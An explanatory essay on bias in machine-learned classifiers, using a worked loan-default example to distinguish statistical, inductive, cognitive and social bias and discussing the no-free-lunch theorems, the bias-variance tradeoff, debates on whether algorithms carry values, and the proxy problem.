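# Bias in Learned Classifiers: Defect or Product of Learning, and What "Debiased" Can Mean

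## Classifiers, and the different things called their bias

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a category. For example, a spam filter sorts email, and a bank's program may sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. A programmer can write such a rule by hand, but in machine learning a program derives it from examples, and the result depends on the examples and how the program generalises from them. People often complain that learned classifiers are biased, usually meaning that they treat some social group worse than another. Statisticians and computer scientists also use the word for other things, some of them harmless and at least one indispensable. Disputes over whether anyone can remove bias from a classifier often depend on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

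### How a classifier is trained

The bank's training examples are records of past borrowers. Each record lists features, such as income and credit history, and has a label of 1 if the bank recorded a default or 0 if it recorded repayment. The target is what the bank wants to know about a new applicant. The label can differ from the target, since a clerk's error may have given a reliable borrower a 1.

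Training starts from a formula that uses adjustable weights to turn features into a number, the score. At first the weights may be arbitrary and the scores useless. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels. The most common one, according to *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020), is the sum of (score − label)² over all examples. A defaulter with a score of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the total; if a change of weights raises that score to 0.8, the contribution drops to 0.04. The training program keeps changing the weights to reduce the total. A loss of this kind measures only how large the errors are, regardless of who bears them.

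The chapter *Classification* in the standard textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) explains that squared loss over a whole population is smallest when the score for each combination of features equals the share of people with those features who default. If 30 of every 100 applicants with a certain income and history default, the ideal score for all 100 is 0.3. That score matches the group's default rate but doesn't distinguish the 30 who default from the 70 who don't. Real training only approximates this ideal, because most combinations of features don't appear in a finite set of records.

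To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold above which it flags an applicant as a likely defaulter. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that flagging a repayer costs the bank 1 unit and missing a defaulter costs 4. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p and not flagging has an expected cost of 4p, so flagging is cheaper when p exceeds 1/5. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 1/2. More data would improve the estimate of p, but the bank would still have to decide how to weigh its own losses against those of a reliable applicant whom it turns away.

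### The loan example

Suppose the bank tries its classifier on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. To see how well the classifier does, it lends to all 2,000 regardless of the flags and waits. (The numbers are invented, and a real bank would rarely be so generous; it normally never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters, flagged | 120 | 240 |
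| Defaulters, missed | 80 | 160 |
| Repayers, wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Repayers, not flagged | 720 | 440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Several rates follow from these counts, and they differ mainly in what goes under the division line.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | defaulters ÷ all applicants | 20% | 40% |
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 20% | 40% |
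| False positive rate | flagged repayers ÷ all repayers | 10% | 26.7% |
| False negative rate | missed defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | flagged defaulters ÷ all flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 84% | 68% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the least informative here. A classifier that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate in group A and 60% accurate in group B, not far behind the real one, but it would be useless to the bank.

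The false positive rate is the probability that someone who will repay is flagged, so the divisor is everyone who actually repays, 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by everyone whom the classifier predicts to have the trait. On the loan figures, that gives 80 out of 200 in group A and 160 out of 400 in group B, which is 40% in both. This is the complement of precision, usually called the false discovery rate. A reader who relied on the entry's definition would conclude that the classifier makes wrongful flags equally often in the two groups, but a repayer in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to get one. The same entry has the right idea a few paragraphs earlier, in describing the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. There it compares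 Black and white defendants who did not go on to reoffend.

So the classifier is equal across groups by some of these measures and unequal by others. Researchers have based competing definitions of fairness on different rows of the table, and an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy all of them when base rates differ between groups.

### Four senses of the word

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimator's average result and the true value. A kitchen scale is biased if it reads 20 grams heavy on average, but not if its readings scatter evenly around the true weight, however widely, because those errors cancel over many weighings. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between systematic and random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, and add that statistical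 bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well. Two programs might learn from the same records of past borrowers. One can only draw a straight boundary between defaulters and repayers, while the other gives each new applicant the label of the most similar past borrower. Both may fit every record and still disagree about the next applicant. A learner with no inductive bias would have no basis for preferring one prediction to another. Hellström and colleagues trace this use of the word "bias" to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the need for biases in learning.

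Cognitive bias is a feature of human judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described mental shortcuts that usually work well but lead to predictable errors. In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were around 45% among people who had seen 65 and around 25% among those who had seen 10. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open whether AI systems could or should have biases like this. A classifier as simple as the loan classifier would acquire such a bias indirectly, through its labels. If the labels record the opinions of a loan officer who was anchored on some irrelevant figure, the classifier learns to predict anchored opinions.

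Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves social groups. The gap between 10% and 26.7% is one example. Another is the gap in approvals, since a bank that lent only to unflagged applicants would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Schwartz and colleagues cite US federal hiring guidelines under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Those guidelines do not govern lending, but group B's approval rate, at three quarters of group A's, would fall below their threshold.

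A system can have one of these kinds of bias without another. The share of each group that the loan classifier flags can be treated as an estimate of that group's default rate. It flags 200 people in group A, where 200 default, and 400 in group B, where 400 default. If the numbers match like this on average, the estimate has no statistical bias in either group, but the classifier's false positives are still socially biased. The kitchen scale has statistical bias but no social bias, because it is wrong by the same amount for every cook. The wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates regardless of their social group. A program that learns to predict tides from past tides needs an inductive bias but has no social groups to treat differently. A clerk's written rule to refuse everyone from group B is socially biased but involves no learning.

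The presence of bias in any of these senses does not settle whether something is wrong. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, point out that some statistically biased behaviour is morally unobjectionable and some statistically unbiased predictions are morally unacceptable. The presence of social bias does not settle the question either. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that puts older adults and young children first in line for flu shots. Most people would want the model to treat age groups differently in this case, because those groups face a higher risk.

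The word "bias" also has unrelated uses. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) explains that in a neural network, the "bias" is a constant added to a unit's weighted inputs, which shifts the point at which the unit responds. Proposals to debias a network do not involve deleting this constant.

### What researchers mean by it

Ghosh and Wilson checked whether papers on bias define the term, given its many senses. They searched ten years of work from the ACL Anthology, which collects research on language technology; FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability; and the general AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. For NeurIPS and AAAI, they took only the first 250 Google Scholar results each. The search produced 727 papers, of which 189 remained after two rounds of screening by hand. All 189 concerned bias or harm connected to human identity or opinion in AI systems. In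 January 2025, Ghosh and Wilson recorded, among other things, whether each of these papers defined "bias" and how.

They found no definition in 155 of the papers (82%). Of those, 61 gave only examples of biased output, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 gave only a metric, such as the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved images. The 82% figure depends on whether a metric counts as a definition. If it does, about two thirds of the papers had one. A formula does define what the researchers measured, but it leaves open why a value other than zero is a fault, which is a large omission for a field that sets out to remove bias.

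Ghosh and Wilson also report that the papers generally treat bias as something bad to be removed. They mostly infer this from what the papers do, since researchers who try to debias a system presumably think its bias is bad; the negative sense is explicit in 32 cases. The screening excluded studies of bias unrelated to identity or opinion, such as a model's tendency to favour items by their position in a list, so the result describes one research community rather than all of machine learning. Even neighbouring work can look different. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) found a concrete definition in 75% of the papers it examined on that narrower subject.

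The negative sense of "bias" is far from universal in AI research. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, collected 6,520 articles that mention bias and analysed the abstracts with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. They kept 18 topics and read the most representative papers in each. Bias was a distortion or an injustice in some topics, while in others it was a setting to tune or something engineers added on purpose, as when a search system favours the parts of a document that match the query. Part of this variety arises because a search for the word "bias" also finds papers about the constants in neural networks, which aren't evidence of anyone's attitude to discrimination. The deliberate uses are better evidence that bias isn't always negative, because engineers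 bias those systems in one direction and they work better as a result.

Reference works disagree too. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as performance or outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate. Schwartz and colleagues hold that bias is not always negative and that no AI system can reach zero risk of it. If bias is unjust by definition, the question of whether it is a defect is already settled. The question is meaningful only if one can identify a bias before judging whether anything is wrong with it, so "social bias" here means a difference between groups, whether or not that difference is wrong.

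A bias in a classifier learned from examples may be a defect, which a properly made classifier would lack, or a product of learning, which the process yields even when every step works as intended. It can also be both, because "product of learning" describes where a bias comes from, while "defect" judges it against a standard. For example, a classifier could learn exactly what its examples contain and be worse as a result.

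Removing bias would also mean something different for each kind of bias. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, observe that "biased" usually has an unstated "relative to", and so does "debiased". The loan classifier's estimates of the two default rates need no correction. Its inductive bias cannot be removed without losing the predictions too. To lower its false positive rate in group B to group A's 10%, the bank would have to wrongly flag 60 of group B's repayers instead of 160. If it did this only by raising the threshold for that group, it would generally miss more of the group's defaulters.

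## Why learning from examples requires assumptions the examples do not supply

Records of past borrowers do not by themselves determine what a program should predict about the next one. Tom Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise at all. Such a learner would have to keep every rule that fits its examples, and for any borrower not among them, half of those rules would predict repayment and half default.

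### Eight kinds of applicant, 256 rules

Suppose the bank records only three yes/no features of each applicant: whether the applicant has missed a payment, has another loan, and rents a home. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. Suppose also that applicants of the same kind always behave alike, which is unrealistic but makes learning easier. A rule decides whether to flag each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The bank has labels for five of the kinds.

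| Kind | Missed a payment | Has another loan | Rents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | unknown |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | unknown |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | unknown |

Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels reduce 256 rules to 8. These rules, R1 to R8, all make the same decisions about kinds 1 to 5, and together they cover every possible set of decisions about the other three.

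| Flag this kind? | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kind 7 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Kind 8 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

In every row, four rules flag the applicant and four don't. This would happen with any other five labels too. Reversing a surviving rule's decision about kind 7 alone produces another rule that fits all five records, because none of them concerns kind 7. The surviving rules therefore come in pairs that disagree about kind 7, and the same is true for any other kind without a label. Adding features leaves a larger share of kinds without labels for the same number of records. With 20 yes/no features there are over a million kinds of applicant, and a bank with 1,000 records has no label for more than 99.9% of them.

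Assigning probabilities to the rules does not by itself break the tie between those that fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a Bayesian statistician, who starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updates it as data come in. To avoid favouring any rule, the statistician gives all 256 the same prior. After five labels, each of the eight remaining rules has a probability of 1/8, and the probability that an applicant of kind 7 will default is still 1/2, as it was before the bank had any records. An uneven prior would help, but it is itself an inductive bias. A frequentist statistician, who tests hypotheses without giving them probabilities, introduces this bias by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

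Now suppose the learner is limited to rules that use one feature or none. There are eight of these, including "flag everyone" and "flag no one", and only R4, which flags everyone who has missed a payment, fits the records. R4 therefore determines the prediction for all three unseen kinds. A learner that adds up points for each feature and flags applicants above a cut-off makes a weaker assumption, and its predictions are less definite. Of the rules that fit the records, only R1, R2, R3, R4 and R8 have this form, so the vote is now four to one against flagging kind 6, and three to two in favour of flagging kinds 7 and 8.

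These are restriction biases, which exclude some rules from the start. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) contrasts them with preference biases, which rank the rules a learner could return. A program that can represent all 256 rules but tries those with the fewest features first has a preference bias, and would also return R4.

Nothing in the five records supports R4 over its rivals. Perhaps R1 is true, and people with another loan always repay because their other lender vetted them carefully. In that case the single-feature learner is wrong about kinds 7 and 8, although it fits every example it has.

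### Hume's problem in a loan office

The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies people's expectation that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic doesn't justify it, since a pattern that has always held could fail tomorrow without contradiction. Experience doesn't either, because the argument that past patterns have usually continued, and so will continue, relies on that same expectation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that mathematical results about learners correspond only to the part of Hume's argument about logic. A proof that a learner could fail does not rule out good empirical reasons to think it will succeed. Hume's charge of circularity is a further argument that cannot be derived by counting possible rules.

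The assumption that nature is uniform, so that the future resembles the past, is too vague to help, even if it is true. Emanuele Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, imagines that tomorrow's world resembles today's in having blue skies but differs in having apples without seeds. The bank has this problem with kind 7, which differs from kind 4, which defaulted, only in having another loan, and from kind 3, which repaid, only in having missed a payment. "Similar applicants behave similarly" therefore supports both predictions, and the bank has to decide which similarity matters. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one theory.

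Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought Hume had made a logical slip. Every inference from examples needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A bank can make assumptions about borrowers, and a botanist about apples, without assuming that nature as a whole is uniform. These narrower assumptions are easier to examine, since the bank can look for evidence about borrowers. But that evidence supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, which need justifying too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this threatens an endless regress. They conclude that machine learning faces the problem of induction but doesn't make it deeper.

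### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert, followed by Cullen Schaffer, turned this kind of counting into what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For yes/no labels, the basic result goes as follows. Take any algorithm that turns a set of labelled examples into a rule. Count its mistakes only on cases outside the examples, and treat all mistakes as equally bad. Then average over every possible way of labelling the cases, with the same weight for each. The result is the same for every algorithm:

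average error rate on unseen cases = 1/2

Any of the eight surviving rules could be the true one. Whichever rule a learner picks, it makes no mistakes about the three unseen kinds in one of the eight cases, one mistake in three cases, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. The average across the eight cases is 1.5 mistakes out of 3. A learner that looked for the single-feature rule and then reversed its decisions about unseen cases would return R5 instead of R4 and have the same average.

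Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, for instance, the bank tests several classifiers on records it has held back and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. On Wolpert's view, this has no better formal justification than keeping the one that makes the most. His later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) includes a formula in which a learner's performance depends on an inner product, which measures how well the learner's preferences among rules match the probabilities of the possible worlds. The mathematics gives no reason to expect a good match.

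The theorem's weak point is its equal weighting, which makes the label of each unseen case a fair coin toss, whatever the records contain. No learner can beat a coin toss, so they all do equally badly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), agree that learning is impossible in this scenario and becomes possible only if one excludes it. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes the theorem's dependence on this assumption precise using Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. If the entropy is known to be low, the weighting cannot be equal and the original theorem no longer applies.

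Wolpert answered that the user of an algorithm must show that the real world is one of those that favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody needs to accept the equal weighting. If the weights are degrees of belief, someone has to justify making them equal, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires this. If they are physical chances, some process must pick the correct labelling of loan applicants at random from all possible ones, and Wolpert gives no reason to believe in such a process. This seems right. A sceptic who refuses to assume that the world is orderly must still assume the equal weighting to claim that all algorithms are equal on average.

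Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the average. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. If R5 is true, the single-feature learner is wrong about all three unseen kinds, while a program built to return R5 is right about them. This doesn't show that the two are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gordon Belot's results on a different task, predicting the next item in an endless sequence. For any learner in that setting, another succeeds in all the same situations and in others too, so some learners are better than others but none is best.

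They add that many standard methods don't work from data alone. An analyst gives the program both the records and a set of candidate rules, and the program returns the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the records. If there are N candidates and n randomly drawn records, the program's expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With 20 yes/no features, 42 rules use one feature or none, and the bound for 1,000 records is about 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the candidates include every possible rule on those features, the bound is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless we restrict the candidates.

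By the same mathematics, a program that picked the candidate rule with the most mistakes would approach the worst rule on the analyst's list. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is therefore better justified, contrary to the claim that all methods are equivalent. But it is justified only relative to the other rules on the list, and if all 42 are poor, the best one is poor too. The justification also assumes that future applicants come from the same unchanging source as the records, which is a technical version of the uniformity that Hume questioned.

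### Why a biased estimate can be closer to the truth

An inductive bias can be wrong, so one might want to keep it as weak as possible. Statistics gives a reason not to. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time on a fresh random sample of borrowers, and looking at its score for one applicant with features x. Call the score f and its average over all these samples μ. Let y be 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise, and let m be the true share of defaulters among people with features x. As the lecture notes *Biases* (Wong, 2022) show, the average squared error splits into three parts:

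E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − μ)²] + (μ − m)² + E[(m − y)²]

This follows from writing f − y as (f − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − y) and squaring it. The products of different brackets average to zero because f averages to μ, y averages to m, and the random choice of training sample does not affect whether a new applicant defaults. The first term on the right is the variance, which measures how much the score changes from one training sample to another. The middle term is the square of the statistical bias, the gap between the average score and the truth. The last term is noise, which no classifier can reduce without more information about the applicant.

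Accepting some bias can reduce the total error if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. Suppose the bank wants to estimate the default rate in group A, which is 20%, and has only 10 randomly chosen records from that group. (There is no noise term here because the bank is estimating a fixed rate.) The share of defaulters among the 10 has no statistical bias, so its average squared error equals its variance, 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. Suppose the bank also knows that the default rate across both groups is 30%, and takes the midpoint between 30% and the share it observed. This estimate averages 25%, so its bias is 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the average squared error. Halving the weight of the observed share cuts the variance to a quarter, 0.004. The average squared error is now 0.0065, less than half of what it was.

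With 1,000 records, the unbiased estimate is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.00016 compared with about 0.0025 for the biased one. The two are equally accurate at 48 records, and the biased one is better with fewer. Whether the bias helps therefore depends on how much data the bank has and how wrong it is to assume that group A resembles everyone else. In group B, where the true rate is 40%, the biased method gives 35% on average. The bank would be making group A look riskier than it is and group B look safer, purely to improve accuracy.

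The bias in the formula is statistical bias, which differs from Mitchell's inductive bias. A learner that can draw only straight boundaries has an inductive bias whatever the true boundary looks like. That restriction need not produce statistical bias if the true boundary is straight, but if it is curved, the learner will be systematically wrong in some places however many records it gets. The two kinds of bias are generally connected because a strong restriction makes a learner less sensitive to chance patterns in its sample but risks excluding the truth.

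On the classical view, an analyst should look for a set of candidate rules that is neither too small nor too large. If the set is too small, even the best rule in it predicts badly (underfitting). If it is too large, the learner fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases (overfitting). Modern neural networks don't follow this pattern. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, they can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, and the sets of rules they can represent are so large that the classical guarantees are of no use for them.

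There is little doubt that neural networks have a bias. A popular explanation is that training favours simple rules among all those that fit perfectly, which would be a preference bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a set of rules with success on new cases. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of an individual rule, for example its small weights, and have no such theorem, so it is unclear why the bias of neural networks works so well. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) finds sources of this bias in the loss function, in penalties on large weights and even in the step size of the training program. It argues that transformers, a type of network that works well on text, images and sound, are biased too. Their success across many tasks shows that their bias suits those tasks, which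 are a tiny fraction of all possible labellings.

### Do these assumptions carry moral values?

The assumptions so far have been about borrowers, and they could be true or false. Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that assumptions of this kind also carry moral and political values. She sets aside the social patterns in training data and the commercial pressures on engineers, and concludes that even an ideal engineer could not build a value-free program, at least if the program uses real data and affects people.

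The argument starts from underdetermination, meaning that evidence alone never singles out one conclusion. Any inference that goes beyond the evidence therefore needs what Johnson calls canons of inference, which reduce the possibilities to a manageable number. She also calls them biases, in a neutral sense that refers to this function. A preference for simple rules is one example. Defenders of value-free science can accept this. They hold that scientists should base their inferences only on epistemic values, which serve the search for truth, and not on social or political ones. The usual list of epistemic values comes from Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

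Johnson's next premise, taken from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that epistemic values can't be sharply separated from other values. One of the two arguments she finds for it concerns how people choose between canons of epistemic values. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with what scientists already accept. Longino's feminist alternative favours novelty, because accepted theories have helped to obscure women's situation. Someone who chooses consistency over novelty can't defend that choice by appealing to consistency, and Johnson thinks the defence will eventually depend on social or political preferences.

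The other argument is about what a canon such as simplicity means in practice in a particular society. Clinical trials of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992, relied on the simple assumption that men were the standard case. They ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson concludes that in a society that already ranks men first, a preference for simplicity incorporates that ranking.

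The Ambien case is weaker evidence than it looks. The assumption that men and women needed the same dose was physiologically false, and anyone who cared only about the truth had reason to check it. Social attitudes may well explain why nobody did for twenty years. If so, the case shows how values can influence which assumptions go unexamined, but it leaves open whether simplicity has an epistemic role of its own.

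In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, Tom Sterkenburg replies that parts of Johnson's argument are too quick. He separates causes from reasons. Values are trivially among the causes of every program, because somebody wanted it built, so the relevant question is whether the engineers' reasons for their assumptions are epistemic. His main example is a 1989 neural network by Yann LeCun and colleagues that learned to read handwritten digits from US mail. They designed it on the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. That is a belief about images, and they adopted it because they expected it to make the network more accurate. Underdetermination implies that the network needed some such assumption, but not that the assumption had to be a moral one.

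Sterkenburg also notes that if Hume was right and no epistemic reason ultimately justifies induction, moral values don't justify it either. A commitment to equality, for example, is no evidence that future borrowers will resemble past ones. Ravit Dotan had argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between hypotheses, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates instead. Sterkenburg makes the related objection that beliefs about the subject matter are candidates too, and that people hold those beliefs because they think they are accurate.

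Sterkenburg grants, however, that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable in practice. LeCun and colleagues trained their network on squared error rather than the more direct measure, the number of misread digits, because the training method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. They also had to pick starting weights, and they had no epistemic reason to pick those particular ones. Sterkenburg leaves open whether considerations like how much computation a method needs count among the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. If they do, Johnson's conclusion holds, but in many cases the value involved will be convenience. He also concedes that it may be impossible to separate the learner's design from earlier choices, such as what to predict and how to measure error, where social considerations enter more directly.

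Johnson also argues from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program switches on office lights, but not if it keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The loan threshold in the previous section also depended on how bad mistakes would be.

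Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A risk score given to a judge might seem to be an example. Rudner had already answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted that it is correct, which is also a risk. Johnson doesn't insist on this answer, but points out that most programs go on to classify people, so Jeffrey's objection doesn't apply to most machine learning.

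Sterkenburg largely leaves this argument aside, while noting that philosophers generally regard it as the strongest of its kind. The argument does show that a program that makes decisions about people embodies a judgement about which mistakes are worse, but Mitchell's point is different. A bank that reported only probabilities and never set a threshold would still need an inductive bias to estimate them, and its reasons for choosing that bias could be entirely about borrowers.

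The counting argument proves that a learner needs some inductive bias to predict unseen cases, but not that it needs any particular one, and it doesn't yet imply anything about social bias. Suppose that most applicants of kind 7 belong to group B. A learner confined to single-feature rules returns R4, which flags all kind 7 applicants. A learner with a different bias might return R1, which flags none of them. Both rules fit the five records perfectly. If the bank used R4, it couldn't excuse the effect on group B by saying that all learning requires bias, because learning didn't require that particular bias. One correctly labeled record of a kind 7 applicant would eliminate one of the two rules.

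## How a learner takes on the patterns of its training environment

More correctly labelled records would help a bank choose between rules such as R1 and R4, so it might hope that enough of them would also rid its classifier of social bias. But the records come from a particular society. If employers there have long underpaid group B, accurate records may show group B defaulting more often, and a classifier that learns well from them will learn that too. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, argues that this is inevitable for programs that make predictions about people in an unjust society. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

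1. A learner predicts well in its training environment only if it uses regularities that hold there.
2. Unjust social arrangements produce some of those regularities.
3. Nothing in the training examples marks which regularities these are.
4. So a learner that predicts well will use the unjustly produced regularities too, wherever they help and nothing else prevents it.

This can be called the argument from adjustment, because it treats bias as a learner's adjustment to its surroundings. The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose banks in two cities hold identical records, in which group B defaults twice as often as group A. In one city, employers refuse to promote members of group B, while in the other, most members of group B are in their first year of work. The same training program, run on the same records, returns the same classifier for both cities. Richer records might let an analyst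 tell the cities apart, but the loss function would still measure only errors, and a pattern with an unjust cause can reduce errors as much as any other pattern.

Human vision depends on a similar adjustment. The image on the retina is flat, so a shaded disc could be a bump, a dent or a flat drawing of either. Most people see a disc that is brighter at the top as a bump, because the visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above, which is usually true on land. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines deep-sea creatures for whom light comes from cracks in the seabed. Their visual systems would need the opposite assumption, and a human visual system there would confuse bumps with dents. A robot that learned to get around on land would also have to pick up the assumption about overhead light, and Johnson thinks a program that learns to predict people's lives picks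 up stereotypes in the same way.

The comparison makes the environment look more decisive than it is. Chimpanzees live under the same sun as humans, but *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* describes research suggesting that they assume light comes from the side. A visual system's assumptions must therefore depend on its own makeup as well as its surroundings, much as two learners with different inductive biases can draw different rules from the same records. Social patterns also differ from the sun's position because people made them and can change them. Johnson accepts this, and expects programs to keep adopting stereotypes until people build a society in which stereotypes predict badly.

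### Bias without a biased rule

A program can acquire a social bias even if nobody wrote one into it. Johnson demonstrates this with a nearest-neighbour program. Given the length and width of an unknown object, the program finds the five most similar objects in its records. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, it labels the object a snowboard. The same program can be given records of people's ages, with each person labelled good or bad with computers. If most of the older people in the records are labelled "bad", the program will give a new 70-year-old that label too. The code contains a formula for distance but no statement about old people. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit.

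Records can come to have this pattern in several ways. The engineer might have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media, so that the sample contained unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. Or the person who labelled the records might have underrated old people. Or the records might be an accurate sample of a society in which older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because of discrimination. More careful sampling and labelling would fix the first two problems, but wouldn't remove the pattern in the third case, which is the one the argument from adjustment describes. The program does the same calculation in all three cases, so a bias that emerges from innocent processing may come from either good or bad records.

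### What deleting the group label leaves behind

One obvious remedy is to delete the sensitive feature from the records, but this often fails because other features carry much of the same information. Johnson calls this the "proxy problem". Suppose the bank's 2,000 applicants live in two districts. If the bank deletes the group label but keeps postcodes, an applicant's postcode may still indicate their group.

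| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 900 | 100 |
| Applicants from group B | 100 | 900 |
| Defaulters from group A | 180 | 20 |
| Defaulters from group B | 40 | 360 |
| Default rate of the district | 22% | 38% |

In both districts, 20% of group A and 40% of group B default, so living in South doesn't make anyone more likely to default. But a learner that has only the postcode will give everyone in North a score of 0.22 and everyone in South 0.38. With a threshold of 0.3, the bank flags 10% of group A and 90% of group B. If the bank had kept the group label, it would have flagged none of group A and all of group B.

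Deleting the group label also creates new mistakes. The 100 members of group A who live in South now get a score of 0.38, nearly twice their actual default rate. The deletion made the postcode useful. A learner with both features would have ignored the postcode, because it adds nothing once the group is known. Johnson mentions letting a program refer to race openly to counteract such effects, but leaves this alternative for later work.

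If the bank deleted the postcode as well, it would have to give everyone the same score, the overall default rate of 0.3. The average squared loss is 0.2000 with the group label, 0.2036 with the postcode alone and 0.2100 with neither. This is a small example of what Johnson presents as a dilemma: removing more proxies is likely to make decisions less accurate.

The postcode is an easy case because it matters only as a stand-in for the group. Many real features are proxies but are also relevant in their own right. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and counts their publications. Women write about 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so counting publications puts them at a disadvantage. But a committee that ignored publications would lose evidence about the kind of success it is looking for. Johnson adds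 that the society that shaped this publication gap also shaped the committee's idea of success. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson describes a similar evaluator, Dr. R, who sees only test scores. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, Dr. R's method can be biased against women even though Dr. R never learns who is a woman.

### Word associations in 2017 and since

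The best-known evidence that learners absorb social patterns from ordinary data comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They tested GloVe, a word embedding that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. The numbers are based on which other words appeared near that word in 840 billion words of web text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

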